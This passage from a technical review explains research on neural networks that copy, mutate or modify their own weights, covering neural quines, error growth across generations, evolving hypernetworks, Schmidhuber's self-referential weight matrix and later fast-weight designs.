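The experiment attracted considerable press attention and some criticism. Isaac Godfried, reviewing it for the site Eye on AI in 2018, called the results "more of a fizzle than a bang". He reported that the workshop track of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, had rejected an earlier version of the paper, and that several reviewers had found it quite similar to Schmidhuber's work of the early 1990s. Godfried himself objected that the paper showed no concrete use for a neural quine, and he found the comparison with animals somewhat grandiose.

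Chang and Lipson had themselves called Schmidhuber's design "philosophically very similar", although it relies on giving the network access to its own weights. The complaint about usefulness is harder to answer, because copying a network's file is faster and gives an exact copy. The experiment tested whether ordinary training can get a network to encode its own weights, and showed that this works roughly, for a small network, with the help of regeneration.

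### Copying with the answer supplied

Other networks soon achieved far smaller errors on an easier task. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* builds on work by Gabor and colleagues, whose networks receive a weight's current value along with its position and have to output that value. These networks are granted access to their weights, whereas Chang and Lipson's network stores its self-description. Gabor and colleagues accept a network as a copy, and call it an ε-fixpoint, if it outputs every weight to within a small margin ε. When they trained randomly initialised networks on their own weights in this way, the networks usually became non-trivial ε-fixpoints with ε no larger than 10⁻⁷.

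A two-weight network shows why this is so much easier. If it receives a value v and outputs w₂ × w₁ × v, it copies any value correctly when w₁w₂ = 1. The two equations reduce to this one, and its solutions form a continuous curve that includes (2, 0.5), (4, 0.25) and (1, 1). The network only has to pass a number through unchanged, so it doesn't need to encode anything about its particular weights. Its error of 10⁻⁷ is therefore not comparable with Chang and Lipson's 0.0065.

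The extra slack leaves room for a second task. In *Constructing Organism Networks*, Illium, Zorn and colleagues replaced every weight of a larger network with a tiny network of this kind. Each tiny network had to copy its own weights and also multiply an incoming number by a fixed amount, as the weight it replaced would have done. The basic version has no activation function, so its output is a weighted sum of five inputs: the weight's value, three numbers for its position, and the incoming number. However many weights the tiny network has, it does both tasks perfectly if it meets five conditions: the sum must multiply the value by one, each of the three position numbers by zero, and the incoming number by the required amount.

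All the tiny networks learned both to copy themselves and to do an easy task, adding two numbers. Training alternated between the two jobs, because learning one first and the other afterwards badly disturbed what the networks had already learned. On small 15 × 15 versions of the MNIST digits, the networks began to specialise, some in copying themselves and others in classification. Illium and colleagues could remove the pure copiers with almost no loss of accuracy. Competition between copying and other work reappeared on this harder task, even though these networks were given their weights.

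### Attempts at an exact trained quine

About eight years after Chang and Lipson's paper, a hobbyist returned to the original problem, in which the network isn't given access to its own weights. *I Made A Neural Network That Prints Its Own Weights* describes a network that outputs all 1,020 of its weights and biases in one forward pass. Like Chang and Lipson's network, it avoids the counting argument by excluding a fixed random projection from the weights it must output, but its projection is at the output end, where it expands 20 numbers into 1,020.

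The post treats the quine condition as a set of equations and solves them with Newton's method, which measures how every prediction responds to every weight, then calculates the weight changes that would satisfy all the equations at once if those responses stayed constant. In the two-weight example it converges quickly, going from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.225, 0.45), then to about (0.253, 0.506), and landing within 0.0001 of the quine on the third step. Unlike regeneration, it does not need the solution to be stable. But every step requires an n × n table of responses, which is about a million numbers for the hobbyist's network and would be 404 million for Chang and Lipson's. On the hobbyist's network the method was slow, the error oscillated, and the weights ended up at or near zero.

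The sequel, *I Fixed a Neural Network That's Supposed to Print Its Own Weights*, avoids the zero quine with a method credited to another blogger, Evan Fletcher. After each layer, a normalisation step with no weights of its own rescales the layer's 20 values to a standard spread. Shrinking all the weights then no longer shrinks the predictions in proportion, so the weights stop drifting towards zero. All-zero weights remain a solution, but the normalisation strongly amplifies any small departure from them. In the published code, the optimiser changes the weights only in their role as targets, so each of the 200,000 training steps moves them a little towards the current predictions. This gradual form of regeneration found nonzero weights that closely matched the predictions.

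The design effectively reduces the search to 20 unknowns. Everything the network can output is a mixture of 20 fixed patterns, one for each number that enters the projection. If the network is a quine, its weights must be such a mixture too, so 20 numbers determine all 1,020 of them. Chang and Lipson's network had no such restriction, so training had to find 20,100 values. The hobbyist's copy isn't exact either. The hobbyist attributes this to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and suggests that differences of around 10⁻¹⁵ would be good enough.

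A network can output an exact copy of its weights despite rounding, as Norton's hand-built network does with whole numbers. But rounding makes exact copies hard to reach by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small, continuous steps. Reviewing the field in October 2026, Norton wrote that in earlier networks that output, generate or modify weights, the relation between a network and its parameters was "learned and approximate".

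Some researchers use the errors instead of trying to remove them. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) describes a system by Shvartzman and Ram (2024) in which each network learns both to classify and to copy its own genotype, the code from which it was generated. Mistakes in the copy serve as mutations.

Others avoid the errors by copying text. Schmidgall's network reproduces the program that trains it. It has one output for each possible character, and the program picks the character with the largest output, so the text can be exactly right despite small errors in the outputs. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) includes a 2,104-byte program, written by the language model Qwen3.6 27B, that sets up a one-layer transformer, trains it and saves it as "offspring.model". The new transformer has a vocabulary of 257 tokens, one more than the number of possible bytes, and a context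 length of 4,096 tokens, enough to hold the whole program. As in Schmidgall's experiment, the offspring's weights come from new training.

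## What happens when networks copy themselves over many generations?

When a network outputs a copy of its own weights, a researcher can load that copy into a new network, which may then output a copy of its own weights in turn. Fertility is the ability of a network's descendants to keep replicating. It is harder to achieve than a single good copy because each generation inherits the previous one's errors and adds its own. Norton writes that a trained network that outputs approximate weights "loses information in every generation".

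In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues report that Chang and Lipson's quines became infertile after some generations. Imperfect copying had destroyed their ability to do other tasks, such as classifying digits.

### How errors grow

The two-weight network described earlier receives a weight's value v and outputs w₂ × w₁ × v, so it copies itself perfectly when the product p = w₁w₂ is 1. Otherwise, each of the child's weights is p times the parent's, so the child's product is p³. A product of 0.999 becomes 0.997, then 0.991, then 0.973, and after eight generations it is about 0.001. A product even slightly above 1 grows without limit.

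Better training only delays the collapse. If the two-weight network's product starts with an error of 10⁻⁷, the error Gabor and colleagues' networks reached, the network looks perfect for several generations, but its product falls to 0.24 by the fifteenth.

*Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* describes the same two outcomes in randomly initialised networks, whose weights go to zero or infinity when the networks repeatedly take themselves as input. Illium and colleagues also tested trained networks by adding noise at the start and counting how many rounds of copying they survived. Some kept copying themselves to within 10⁻⁵ even after noise larger than that. On average, the trained networks lasted longer than the simple self-copying networks of earlier work, including some that researchers had constructed to copy perfectly. A small disturbance can still ruin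 the descendants of a network that copies itself perfectly.

Near a set of weights that copies itself exactly, errors follow a simple rule. If a parent's weights are off by e, its child's are off by about

λe + δ,

where λ is a growth factor that depends on the network and δ is any fresh copying error. With λ = 3, as in the example above, errors triple in each generation. With λ = 0.5 they halve, and fresh errors of 0.01 never add up to more than 0.02.

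A network with many weights can have different growth factors for different changes. In the two-weight network, λ is 3 for a small change to the product of the weights but 1 for a change that leaves the product the same. If noise turns the weights (1, 1) into (2, 0.5), every descendant will have (2, 0.5), because the change doesn't affect copying. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar distinction in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. Damage to the constructor, copier or controller makes the offspring sterile, but later generations inherit changes to an extra module that takes no part in copying, and this makes evolution possible.

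### Repairing errors and copying part of the weights exactly

One remedy is to retrain each network before its errors grow. In *Self-Adaptive Robustness of Applied Neural-Network-Soups*, Zorn, Altmann and colleagues put up to ten small networks into a "soup" where they can overwrite one another. In an "attack", one network takes another's weights as input, one at a time, and replaces each with its output. Other steps use gradient descent to train a network either to copy itself or to move to the midpoint of a random group of networks in a simulated space.

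Attacks alone produce no stable copiers except trivial ones. Earlier soups became stable only when the stabilising steps outweighed the disruptive ones. Zorn and colleagues let the rate of each kind of step adjust to how well the networks were doing, and found arrangements in which both the weights and the positions were stable. The networks produce their own weights, but the training software repeatedly supplies the correct values and corrects the networks.

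Gabor, Illium and colleagues (2021) found in *Goals for self-replicating neural networks* that extra tasks could also complement self-replication and even stabilise it. Chang and Lipson, whose network does not receive its weights as input, had instead found a trade-off between the two.

Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev (2021) addressed infertility directly in *Recursively Fertile Self-replicating Neural Agents*. They trained networks to act as "sinks" in the space of possible weights, according to Pedersen and colleagues, so that a slightly disturbed parent still produced a child close to the original. In terms of the rule above, training pushed λ below 1. This worked because the network generated only some of its weights, and the rest passed to the child as exact copies.

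An example with a single weight shows why exact copying helps. Suppose a parent's weight is b, its child's weight is 0.5b + 1, and the numbers 0.5 and 1 are copied exactly. A weight of 2 then reproduces itself, and any error halves with each generation, so 2.1 becomes 2.05, then 2.025. If the network also had to reproduce the 0.5, errors in that number would change which weight reproduces itself. They could also eventually push the number above 1, and errors in b would then grow. The stability of the generated weights depends on the part that is copied exactly, so the experiment does not show that a network can stay fertile while producing all its own weights.

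A sink hinders evolution because it erases useful changes along with harmful ones. For variation to last, some changes must neither grow nor fade. Randazzo and colleagues got their networks to produce varied offspring, but Pedersen and colleagues note that Randazzo's team had explicitly trained the networks for transformations chosen in advance. Exact copying does not produce variation either. In Norton's second design, copies of the 143-unit network fill every block of storage, and then the same cycle of states repeats forever.

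### Copying a description instead of the weights

Copies written as text or bit strings avoid the slow drift of copies written as decimal numbers. Schmidgall's self-copying program creates offspring only after its network has written out the code correctly, so copying errors cannot build up.

To make the programs evolve, Schmidgall deliberately added mutations. Each program produced two offspring with random changes to the learning rate (which scales the training steps), the number of hidden units, and the numbers of noise inputs and auxiliary outputs. At most 16 programs could run at once. When a new one exceeded that limit, a supervising program terminated the oldest, so slow learners tended to be terminated before they could reproduce.

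The first programs took 175 seconds on average to copy themselves. Over the course of 500 programs, the average fell to 41 seconds. The learning rate rose from 0.001 to about 0.015, and the average number of hidden units rose from 16 to 31. The programs therefore got faster by tuning a few settings that Schmidgall had chosen, but did not otherwise change how they trained their networks.

Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, used the networks' own copying mistakes as mutations. Each network, called a SeRANN, has a 100-bit genotype. A separate decoder network, which they trained on a million example programs and then froze, turns the bits into Python code for the SeRANN's architecture and training settings. Gradient descent trains the SeRANN from random weights to classify MNIST digits and to copy any genotype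 it receives. The SeRANN then receives its own genotype and outputs the genotypes of its offspring, which do not inherit its weights.

Networks that classify more digits correctly have more offspring on average, and offspring whose code will not run are removed. Shvartzman and Ram call classification accuracy "fertility", a word used differently here. Their main experiment followed 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each generation took 17.5 minutes on eight graphics processors, for a total of about 73 days of computing.

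In the first 15 generations, the average copy contained between two and seven wrong bits. In the last 500 generations, the average was as low as 0.04, so roughly 96% of copies were perfect. One inherited setting determined how training effort was split between copying and classification. Some mutations that favoured copying cut the error rate by several per cent while reducing classification accuracy only slightly, and the networks that carried them had more surviving descendants.

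A mutation around generation 805 shows the risk of sacrificing copying for classification. It moved one layer from copying to classification, which raised accuracy from 93% to 96%. But the average number of wrong bits per copy jumped from under 0.02 to 5.5, and the share of offspring with working code fell from 99.9% to 6%. One surviving child happened to have six further mutations that together undid the change. Its accuracy was 94%, and 99.6% of its own offspring had working code.

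The experiment shows that accurate copying can evolve without anyone setting a mutation rate, because lineages that copy badly leave fewer survivors. Each network inherits only a short description of an architecture and learns to classify and copy through gradient descent, so the experiment doesn't show that accurate copying of weights can evolve.

### A hypernetwork that mutates its own copies

Pedersen and colleagues wanted inherited weights to change without gradient descent. They started with a graph hypernetwork, which generates weights for another network from a diagram of that network's computation. Each node in the diagram is a step, such as a layer. The hypernetwork represents each type of node by a learned list of 32 numbers, updates each list using the connected nodes, and turns the result into weights.

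Their self-referential version has two modules for generating weights. A deterministic module writes the weights of a policy network, a small network that chooses actions in a game or controls a simulated robot. A stochastic module generates random changes to a copy of the hypernetwork itself. Reproduction works as follows:

1. Software makes an exact copy of the parent's weights.
2. The parent processes the diagram of its own architecture and outputs a list of standard deviations for each node.
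3. Software draws random numbers with these standard deviations and a mean of zero. A fixed random layer expands them into one proposed change for each weight.
4. Software limits each change to between −0.1 and 0.1 and multiplies it by a mutation rate between 0 and 1, which the parent also sets for each node.
5. The child's weights are the copied weights plus these changes and a little constant noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

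The fixed random layer avoids the counting problem in the same way as the hobbyist's output projection. Errors also don't build up through repeated prediction, because the parent never has to predict its own weights. Its input includes the layout of its network but not its weight values.

The parent also has limited control over its children. The random numbers centre on zero, so a change and its opposite are equally likely. The parent can influence how large the changes are and which weights tend to change together, but it doesn't compute which direction would be an improvement. Selection picks out the improvements by testing the children.

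In most of the experiments, the hypernetwork outputs five mutation rates for each node and uses the largest. One high rate is therefore enough to keep mutation on or switch it back on. The constant noise still produces some variation when all five rates are zero, so a later generation can raise them again.

To measure fitness, each hypernetwork generates a policy network, which then attempts a task. The hypernetworks with the best scores become parents of two children each. The main tests were:

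- **CartPole-Switch.** The policy moves a cart to balance a pole, with a maximum score of 500 time steps. Left and right swap at generation 600 and swap back at generation 1,000. With a population of 30, the best individuals regained a perfect score after both switches in all ten runs, usually within a few generations.
- **LunarLander-Switch.** The policy lands a small rocket, and the order of its four controls reverses at the same two points. With a population of 300, all three runs recovered quickly.
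- **Ant-v5.** The policy learns to walk with a simulated four-legged robot. After 1,000 generations with a population of 150, scores were above 2,000. Standing still gives about 1,000, and the maximum is around 4,000.

Pedersen and colleagues compared their method with five other evolutionary algorithms on CartPole-Switch. All five found good policies before the first switch, but none recovered consistently after both switches. One of them, OpenES, never adapted to the reversed controls and appeared to do well at the end only because the controls had returned to their original setting.

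The comparison doesn't show why the hypernetworks did better. The other algorithms evolved the policy's weights directly, while the hypernetwork method evolved a much larger system that generates those weights. A hypernetwork produces a whole layer from one node's representation, so a small mutation could change many policy weights together, which might be what is needed when the controls reverse. Two of the other algorithms also evolved their mutation rates, so an adjustable rate alone was not enough to match the hypernetworks. A better comparison would use a graph hypernetwork with ordinary random mutations, to show how much the self-generated mutations add.

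Pedersen and colleagues also conclude that the hypernetworks learned to control their own mutation. Their evidence is the average distance between the weights of individuals in the population, which peaked after each switch and fell after breakthroughs on Ant-v5. But even if mutation rates stay the same, this distance can fall when one successful family replaces the others, or rise when all individuals score badly and selection barely favors any over the rest. Plotting the mutation rates would test this conclusion more directly.

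Generating a mutation this way also takes much more computation than drawing random numbers, and the hypernetwork grows quickly with the size of the policy network. Pedersen and colleagues suggest using a fixed random layer for the deterministic module too, which would reduce this growth.

### Where the selection comes from

Each of these designs leaves part of reproduction to something outside the network.

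| System | What passes to the next generation | What comes from outside | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorn and colleagues' soup | weights that a network outputs | correct values and gradient descent | all weights |
| Randazzo and colleagues' agents | some weights generated, others copied exactly | exact copying and initial training | the generated weights |
| Schmidgall's programs | training code | retraining, mutation rules and a population limit | training settings and network size |
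| Shvartzman and Ram's SeRANNs | a 100-bit genotype | decoder, gradient descent and selection | architecture and training settings |
| Pedersen and colleagues' hypernetworks | an exact copy of the weights plus changes | exact copying, random numbers and selection | weights, including those that set mutation rates |

Schmidgall distinguishes artificial selection, which an experimenter designs, from natural selection, in which some replicators outbreed others. Schmidgall's programs come closest to natural selection, because they aren't scored and compete only on how fast they copy themselves. But Schmidgall still made speed matter by limiting the population to 16 programs and setting the rule for which one to kill. Shvartzman and Ram rewarded accuracy on digits, and Pedersen and colleagues rewarded scores in a game or simulation.

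Pedersen and colleagues write that their hypernetworks can "evolve themselves". The hypernetworks generate their own mutations and control how large they are. Their scores improve without gradients, but the improvement depends on separate software that copies every parent exactly, tests the children and discards the worst. A hypernetwork in this system cannot evaluate on its own whether a change to its weights improved it.

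## How can a running network read and change its own weights?

The hypernetworks of Pedersen and colleagues change their children's weights but not their own. Three decades earlier, in a November 1992 technical report and several 1993 papers, Schmidhuber described a network that changes its own weights as it runs. The network selects a weight to read or change by its address. The weights that control reading and changing also have addresses, so the network can read and change them too.

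### The special units

Schmidhuber's design starts from an ordinary recurrent network, in which every unit, including the inputs, connects to every non-input unit. A network with 101 input units and 100 others has (101 + 100) × 100 = 20,100 weights, the same number as Chang and Lipson's quine. Schmidhuber reserves some of the units for self-reference. The table shows one way to divide a network of this size.

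| Units | Type | Number | What they carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary inputs | input | 90 | data from outside |
| eval | input | 10 | the error of each ordinary output |
| val | input | 1 | the value of the weight just read |
| ordinary outputs | non-input | 10 | the network's answers |
| hidden | non-input | 59 | intermediate results |
| ana ("analysing") | non-input | 15 | the address of the weight to read |
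| mod ("modifying") | non-input | 15 | the address of the weight to change |
| Δ | non-input | 1 | the amount to add to that weight |

Each eval unit carries the difference between the right answer and the network's answer at the previous step, or zero if there was no right answer. The network needs this input to base weight changes on its mistakes. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, makes the general point that a network cannot learn a better way of using its errors unless it receives them as input.

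Reading and changing weights takes time, so each input pattern stays the same for several steps. This lets the network make several reads and changes before the next pattern arrives.

### Why 15 units can address 20,100 weights

The simplest scheme would have one ana unit for every weight. Schmidhuber rules this out in a footnote because the network would always have more weights than units. This is the counting problem again, since one more non-input unit in the example network would add 302 weights.

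Binary addresses solve the problem. If each of k units is either 0 or 1, they can form 2^k different patterns, so addressing n weights takes log₂(n) units, rounded up. Fourteen units give 16,384 addresses, which is too few for 20,100 weights, and fifteen give 32,768. The val, ana, mod and Δ units together account for about 8,400 of the network's weights, and fifteen units are enough to address those as well. Doubling the number of weights adds one unit, so even the 27 billion weights of the model that Fan and colleagues studied would need only 35.

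Schmidhuber notes that binary addresses are far from the most compact option. In theory, a single unit could store unlimited information in the digits of its activation, but real computers have limited precision.

### One read and one write

Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, gives one equation for reading and one for writing:

val(t + 1) = sum over all weights w of g(distance from ana(t) to w's address) × w(t)

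w(t + 1) = w(t) + Δ(t) × g(distance from mod(t) to w's address)

The distance is the sum of the squared differences between the units' activations and the digits of the address. The function g equals 1 when the distance is zero and falls quickly towards 0 as the distance grows. The equations include every weight, but if g's peak is narrow enough, only the addressed weight matters.

Suppose that g is e^(−10 × distance) and that weight number 5,000 currently has the value 0.30. In binary, 5,000 is 001001110001000. A read followed by a write then goes like this:

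1. At step 7, the 15 ana units output 001001110001000.
2. At step 8, the val unit receives 0.30. Any other address differs in at least one digit, which makes its g at most 0.00005. The g values of all the other weights add up to less than 0.001, so they hardly affect the reading.
3. At step 9, the mod units output the same address and the Δ unit outputs −0.10.
4. At step 10, weight 5,000 is 0.20.
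5. At step 11, the unit that this weight feeds has an activation that depends on the new value.

The addresses have to be accurate. If each of the 15 ana units is off by 0.1, the distance is 15 × 0.01 = 0.15 and g is only 0.22, so the val unit receives about 0.07 instead of 0.30. The same error in the mod units would shrink the change from −0.10 to −0.02. A wider peak would tolerate such errors but mix in other weights. With g = e^(−distance), for instance, each weight whose address differs in one digit would be multiplied by 0.37 and added in, and there can be 15 such weights. Bukatin and Anthony criticise the 1993 design because its addresses are highly sensitive to small changes, and argue that a network's computations should be robust to noise.

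### Changing how it changes

A write can also alter later writes. Suppose that the connection from an eval unit to the Δ unit has a weight of 0.5 and that the Δ unit outputs the sum of its inputs. An error of 0.4 then contributes 0.2 to the next weight change. If the network adds 0.5 to this weight, the same error contributes 0.4, so the network has doubled its own learning rate. The weights that produced this adjustment also have addresses, so the network could change them later.

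Schmidhuber describes this as embedding a chain of "meta-networks" in the network. The network uses a single list of weights for learning, learning to learn and so on, rather than a separate network for each.

The network still doesn't contain an explicit concept of a weight. Schmidhuber points out that it can only learn how certain activations relate to others, much as people used their synapses (the connections between brain cells) long before anyone knew what synapses were. He also knew of no biological evidence that brains can address individual synapses.

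### Training the starting weights

At first the weights are random, so the network's reads and writes are useless. An outer loop, the fixed training procedure that sets the starting weights, has to make them useful. The network runs through a training sequence, changing its weights as it goes. Gradient descent then adjusts the starting weights to reduce the total error over the sequence. The outer loop then discards the final weights and begins the next sequence from the adjusted starting weights.

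A tiny example shows how this can produce a learning rule. Let the output be a weight w, with an input that is always 1, and let the right answer be d. After its first attempt, the network changes w by m times the error, where m is another weight. The two errors are

first error = d − w

second error = (1 − m) × (d − w)

With d = 1, w = 0.2 and m = 0.5, the errors are 0.8 and 0.4. The total error, half the sum of their squares, is 0.40. Its slope is −1.0 with respect to w and −0.32 with respect to m, so gradient descent raises both. Raising w improves the first answer, and raising m strengthens the correction.

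Now suppose the right answer is 1 in half the sequences and −1 in the other half. No starting value of w suits both, so the total error is lowest when w = 0 and m = 1. Gradient descent thus finds a rule for learning from a single mistake, under which the first answer is always wrong and the second is always right.

The full network has many more steps, but the principle is the same. For every starting weight, the training algorithm keeps track of two kinds of sensitivity: how much a small change in that starting weight would alter each unit's current activation, and how much it would alter each current weight. In an ordinary recurrent network the second kind is trivial, because the weights stay as they started. Here, every write can affect it:

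new sensitivity = old sensitivity + (sensitivity of Δ) × g + Δ × (sensitivity of g)

The middle term covers starting weights that influence the size of the change. The last term covers those that influence the mod units, which select the weight to change. The algorithm updates the activation sensitivities in a similar way, including the effect of reads through the val unit. At each step, it multiplies the errors by the sensitivities of the outputs to get that step's contribution to the slope. These contributions add up to the exact slope if g and the units' activation functions are smooth.

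The algorithm stores one sensitivity for every pair of a current weight and a starting weight, so storage grows with n². Time per step grows with n² log n, because the algorithm also has to work through the digits of the addresses. A network with 20,100 weights needs about 404 million stored numbers and roughly 6 billion basic operations per step. Neither figure rises with the length of the sequence. The introductions of two of the 1993 papers give the time as n log n, but their derivations give n² log n.

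Schmidhuber (1993), in *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change*, also expected many local optima where training could get stuck. The addressing scheme probably contributes to this. When an address is wrong by even one digit, g is close to zero and almost flat, so its slope barely indicates which other weight would have been better to read or change.

### Proof, argument and thought experiment

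The 1993 papers prove that a network of fixed size can have an address for each of its weights, and they derive the exact gradients needed to train it. They also claim that the network could, in principle, run any computable rule for turning weights and errors into weight changes, within the limits of its size and the time available. Schmidhuber argues that a conventional computer works by repeating simple logical operations, which a recurrent network can imitate if it has enough hidden units and enough steps per input. With suitable weights, the network could therefore imitate a computer that runs the desired rule.

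Gradient descent might not find such weights, even though they exist. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the network "must still learn to use this mechanism" and that only experiments could show how practical it was. The papers contain no experiments, and two of them call the design a "thought experiment".

It is also unclear how much the ability to change weights adds. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) shows that a recurrent network with fixed weights can do anything a self-referential one can, as long as an outer loop sets the starting values in both cases. The idea of the proof is that a large enough fixed network can store the other network's weights as activations and compute at each step what that network would do and how its weights would change.

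The result concerns what a network can represent. A fixed network may need to be far larger to imitate a self-modifying one. Storing 20,100 changing weights takes at least 20,100 memory units, and connecting all of these to one another would take about 404 million weights. A self-referential network may also be easier or harder to train than a fixed one. But the 1993 claim that a network could learn its own learning algorithm does not distinguish self-modifying networks, because a fixed network with enough memory could do so too.

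Kirsch and Schmidhuber also prove a more general version of the counting argument. A network with N units has about N² weights, so it can update all of them only by reusing some activations. The 1993 design uses the same 15 mod activations to compute the distance for each of the 20,100 addresses.

### A small reimplementation

Nearly 30 years after the original papers, Irie, Schlag and colleagues wrote in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) that there had been "few if any practical studies" of such networks. They replaced the addresses with a selection method that changes many weights in one step.

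cybertronai's *self-referential-weight-matrix*, a 2026 reimplementation of the 1993 design, stays closer to the original in some respects. It is one of 58 experiments and designs from Schmidhuber's research that AI agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code reimplemented in about 41 hours under one person's direction, according to cybertronai's *Session Report* (2026). The network has six hidden units and 169 trained parameters, and its task is to identify which of four logical functions (AND, OR, XOR or NAND) applies. It first receives all four possible pairs of inputs with the right answers, then has to answer for the same four pairs without being given the answers.

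In the main run, the network got 99.6% of the answers right, and in eight runs from different random starting points it scored between 95.0% and 100%. A network that ignored the examples could score at most 69%, by giving the most common answer for each pair of inputs, so this one did learn to use them.

It is less clear that the network did so by changing its weights. According to the project's page, it had nowhere else to store which function it was dealing with, but its six hidden units also carry information from one step to the next. The weight changes did differ between functions, and most happened while the network was receiving the examples. Running the same network with the changes switched off would show whether it needed them.

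The network is also not fully self-referential. It can change only the 36 connections among its hidden units. These don't include the weights that decide where and how much to change, so the network can't alter how it changes itself. It also has no val unit for reading a weight, and it adds its changes to a fixed set of weights and resets the changes to zero after every eight steps. cybertronai's *RESULTS* accordingly rates the reproduction as "partial". The project has not tested a version with a single set of weights that the network constantly rewrites, as in 1993, and its page predicts that such a version would be much harder to train.

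### Sending the whole weight matrix at once

Connections in dataflow matrix machines can carry whole matrices, so these machines don't need addresses. Each connection multiplies every number in the matrix it carries by the connection's weight. Connections can carry any values that can be multiplied by numbers and added together, since a unit combines its inputs this way.

This makes self-reference fairly simple. Bukatin and Anthony usually make Self, the unit whose output serves as the machine's weights, an accumulator, which adds any incoming changes to its previous output:

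new weights = old weights + changes from other units

Other units can also take Self's output as input, which gives them every current weight at once. The 1993 network would need 20,100 reads to collect 20,100 weights.

Bukatin and Anthony give a small example. The machine has three further units, each of which always outputs the same matrix of changes, here called U₂, U₃ and U₄. The second row of the weight matrix determines which of these reaches Self. It contains a single 1, and the position of the 1 selects the unit:

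| Step | Second row of the weights | Selected changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | U₂ | moves the 1 to the third place |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | U₃ | moves the 1 to the fourth place |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | U₄ | moves the 1 back to the second place |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | U₂ | starts the cycle again |

For example, the second row of U₂ has −1 in the second place and 1 in the third, and every other entry of U₂ is 0. The current weights determine which change is made, and that change alters the weights so that a different change is made next time. The other rows of U₂, U₃ and U₄ could hold further changes to be made at the same time.

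Changing many weights together also avoids partial updates. Bukatin, Matthews and Radul (2016), in *Dataflow matrix machines as programmable, dynamically expandable, self-referential generalized recurrent neural networks*, preferred to modify a network in functional blocks. If a network changes its weights one at a time, some of the changes in a group may go through and others not, which leaves the network in a state with "uncertain properties". An update that arrives as one matrix takes effect all at once. Schmidhuber's equations don't strictly require single changes, and the 1993 papers mention that one could easily devise schemes for changing several weights in parallel.

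This convenience requires each unit to handle values as large as the weight matrix, although storing only the nonzero entries can save a lot of memory. In the example, the contents of U₂, U₃ and U₄ are also built into the units, so the machine can choose among these changes but cannot rewrite them.

People designed these examples by hand, and Bukatin and Anthony present the machines mainly as a way to write programs that can be altered gradually through small numerical adjustments. They suggest that such a machine might learn to update itself by combining simple kinds of update, but they describe their studies of self-modification as "merely scratching the surface".

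## Do self-modifying weight matrices work in practice?

Bukatin and Anthony wrote their matrix updates by hand. In 2022, Irie and colleagues trained a network to produce such updates itself, and other groups have since tried self-modifying networks on text, images and reasoning puzzles. These networks train successfully and often score well. It is harder to tell how much they gain from changing how they learn, because a network that changes some of its weights by a fixed rule can also adapt while it runs.

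### Fast weights and the delta rule

Fast weights are weights that change while a network processes an input sequence. In the basic design, from 1991, a "slow" network changes the weights of a "fast" one. Gradient descent trains the slow weights, which then stay fixed. The fast weights usually start at zero for each new sequence and act as a memory of it.

This memory stores values under keys, and both are lists of numbers. To retrieve a value, the network multiplies the fast weight matrix by the key. The key (1, 0) returns the first column of the matrix, (0, 1) returns the second, and (0.75, 0.25) returns a blend of the two.

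To store something, the network forms an outer product, a table of every number in one list multiplied by every number in another. The outer product of (0.6, −0.4) and the key (1, 0) is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

Adding this table to the fast weights changes the first column and leaves the second alone.

The earliest fast-weight networks simply added new values to whatever the memory already held. The delta rule first looks up the old value and then moves it part of the way towards the new one:

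updated value = old value + rate × (new value − old value)

With a stored value of 0.2, a new value of 0.8 and a rate of 0.5, the result is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. Storing 0.8 repeatedly then gives 0.65, 0.725 and so on, approaching 0.8. Plain addition at the same rate would give 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and would keep growing.

DeltaNet, a 2021 network, uses its slow weights to produce a key, a value, a learning rate and a query for each input. It updates its fast weights with the first three, then uses the query to read its output from them. DeltaNet is the natural comparison for a self-modifying network because the slow weights that control these updates stay fixed after training.

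### One matrix that updates itself

A designer could add a third network to program DeltaNet's slow weights, and Irie and others had tried this in 2021. But the weights of the third network then stay fixed instead. The self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) of Irie and colleagues avoids the endless hierarchy by using one matrix, W, for everything. At step t it computes

y, k, q, β = W_{t−1} φ(x)

v̄ = W_{t−1} φ(k)

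v = W_{t−1} φ(q)

W_t = W_{t−1} + σ(β) (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

Here ⊗ is the outer product, σ is the logistic function, and φ turns a list into positive numbers that add up to 1. In words:

1. The matrix multiplies the input x and produces the output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β.
2. It looks up the key in itself to find the old value, v̄.
3. It looks up the query in itself to find the new value, v.
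4. It moves what it has stored under the key towards the new value.

Suppose W has two columns and the input selects column 1. Suppose also that the resulting key selects column 1, the query selects column 2, and the rows that produce the key and query have the same entries in both columns. The update then moves column 1 towards column 2.

| | Column 2 | Column 1 at the start | After one step | After two steps |
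|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight that gives the output y | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Weight that gives β | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Learning rate σ(β) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The first step repeats the delta-rule calculation above, taking the output from 0.2 to 0.5. It also raises the learning rate, so the second step covers 73% of the remaining distance to the target instead of 50%.

In practice, the matrix produces four learning rates, one for each group of rows that produces the output, the query, the key or the rates themselves. Gradient descent trains only the starting matrix, in an outer loop like the 1993 design's.

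The SRWM can change far more weights in one step than the 1993 network. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the version with one learning rate has 301 rows and 30,100 weights, and a single update can change them all. The 1993 network normally changes one addressed weight at a time, so it would need 30,100 steps to change that many.

The SRWM can't choose those 30,100 changes independently, however. Given the current matrix, 201 numbers determine the whole update: 100 for the key, 100 for the query and one for the rate. Substituting the two lookups into the last equation reveals a further restriction:

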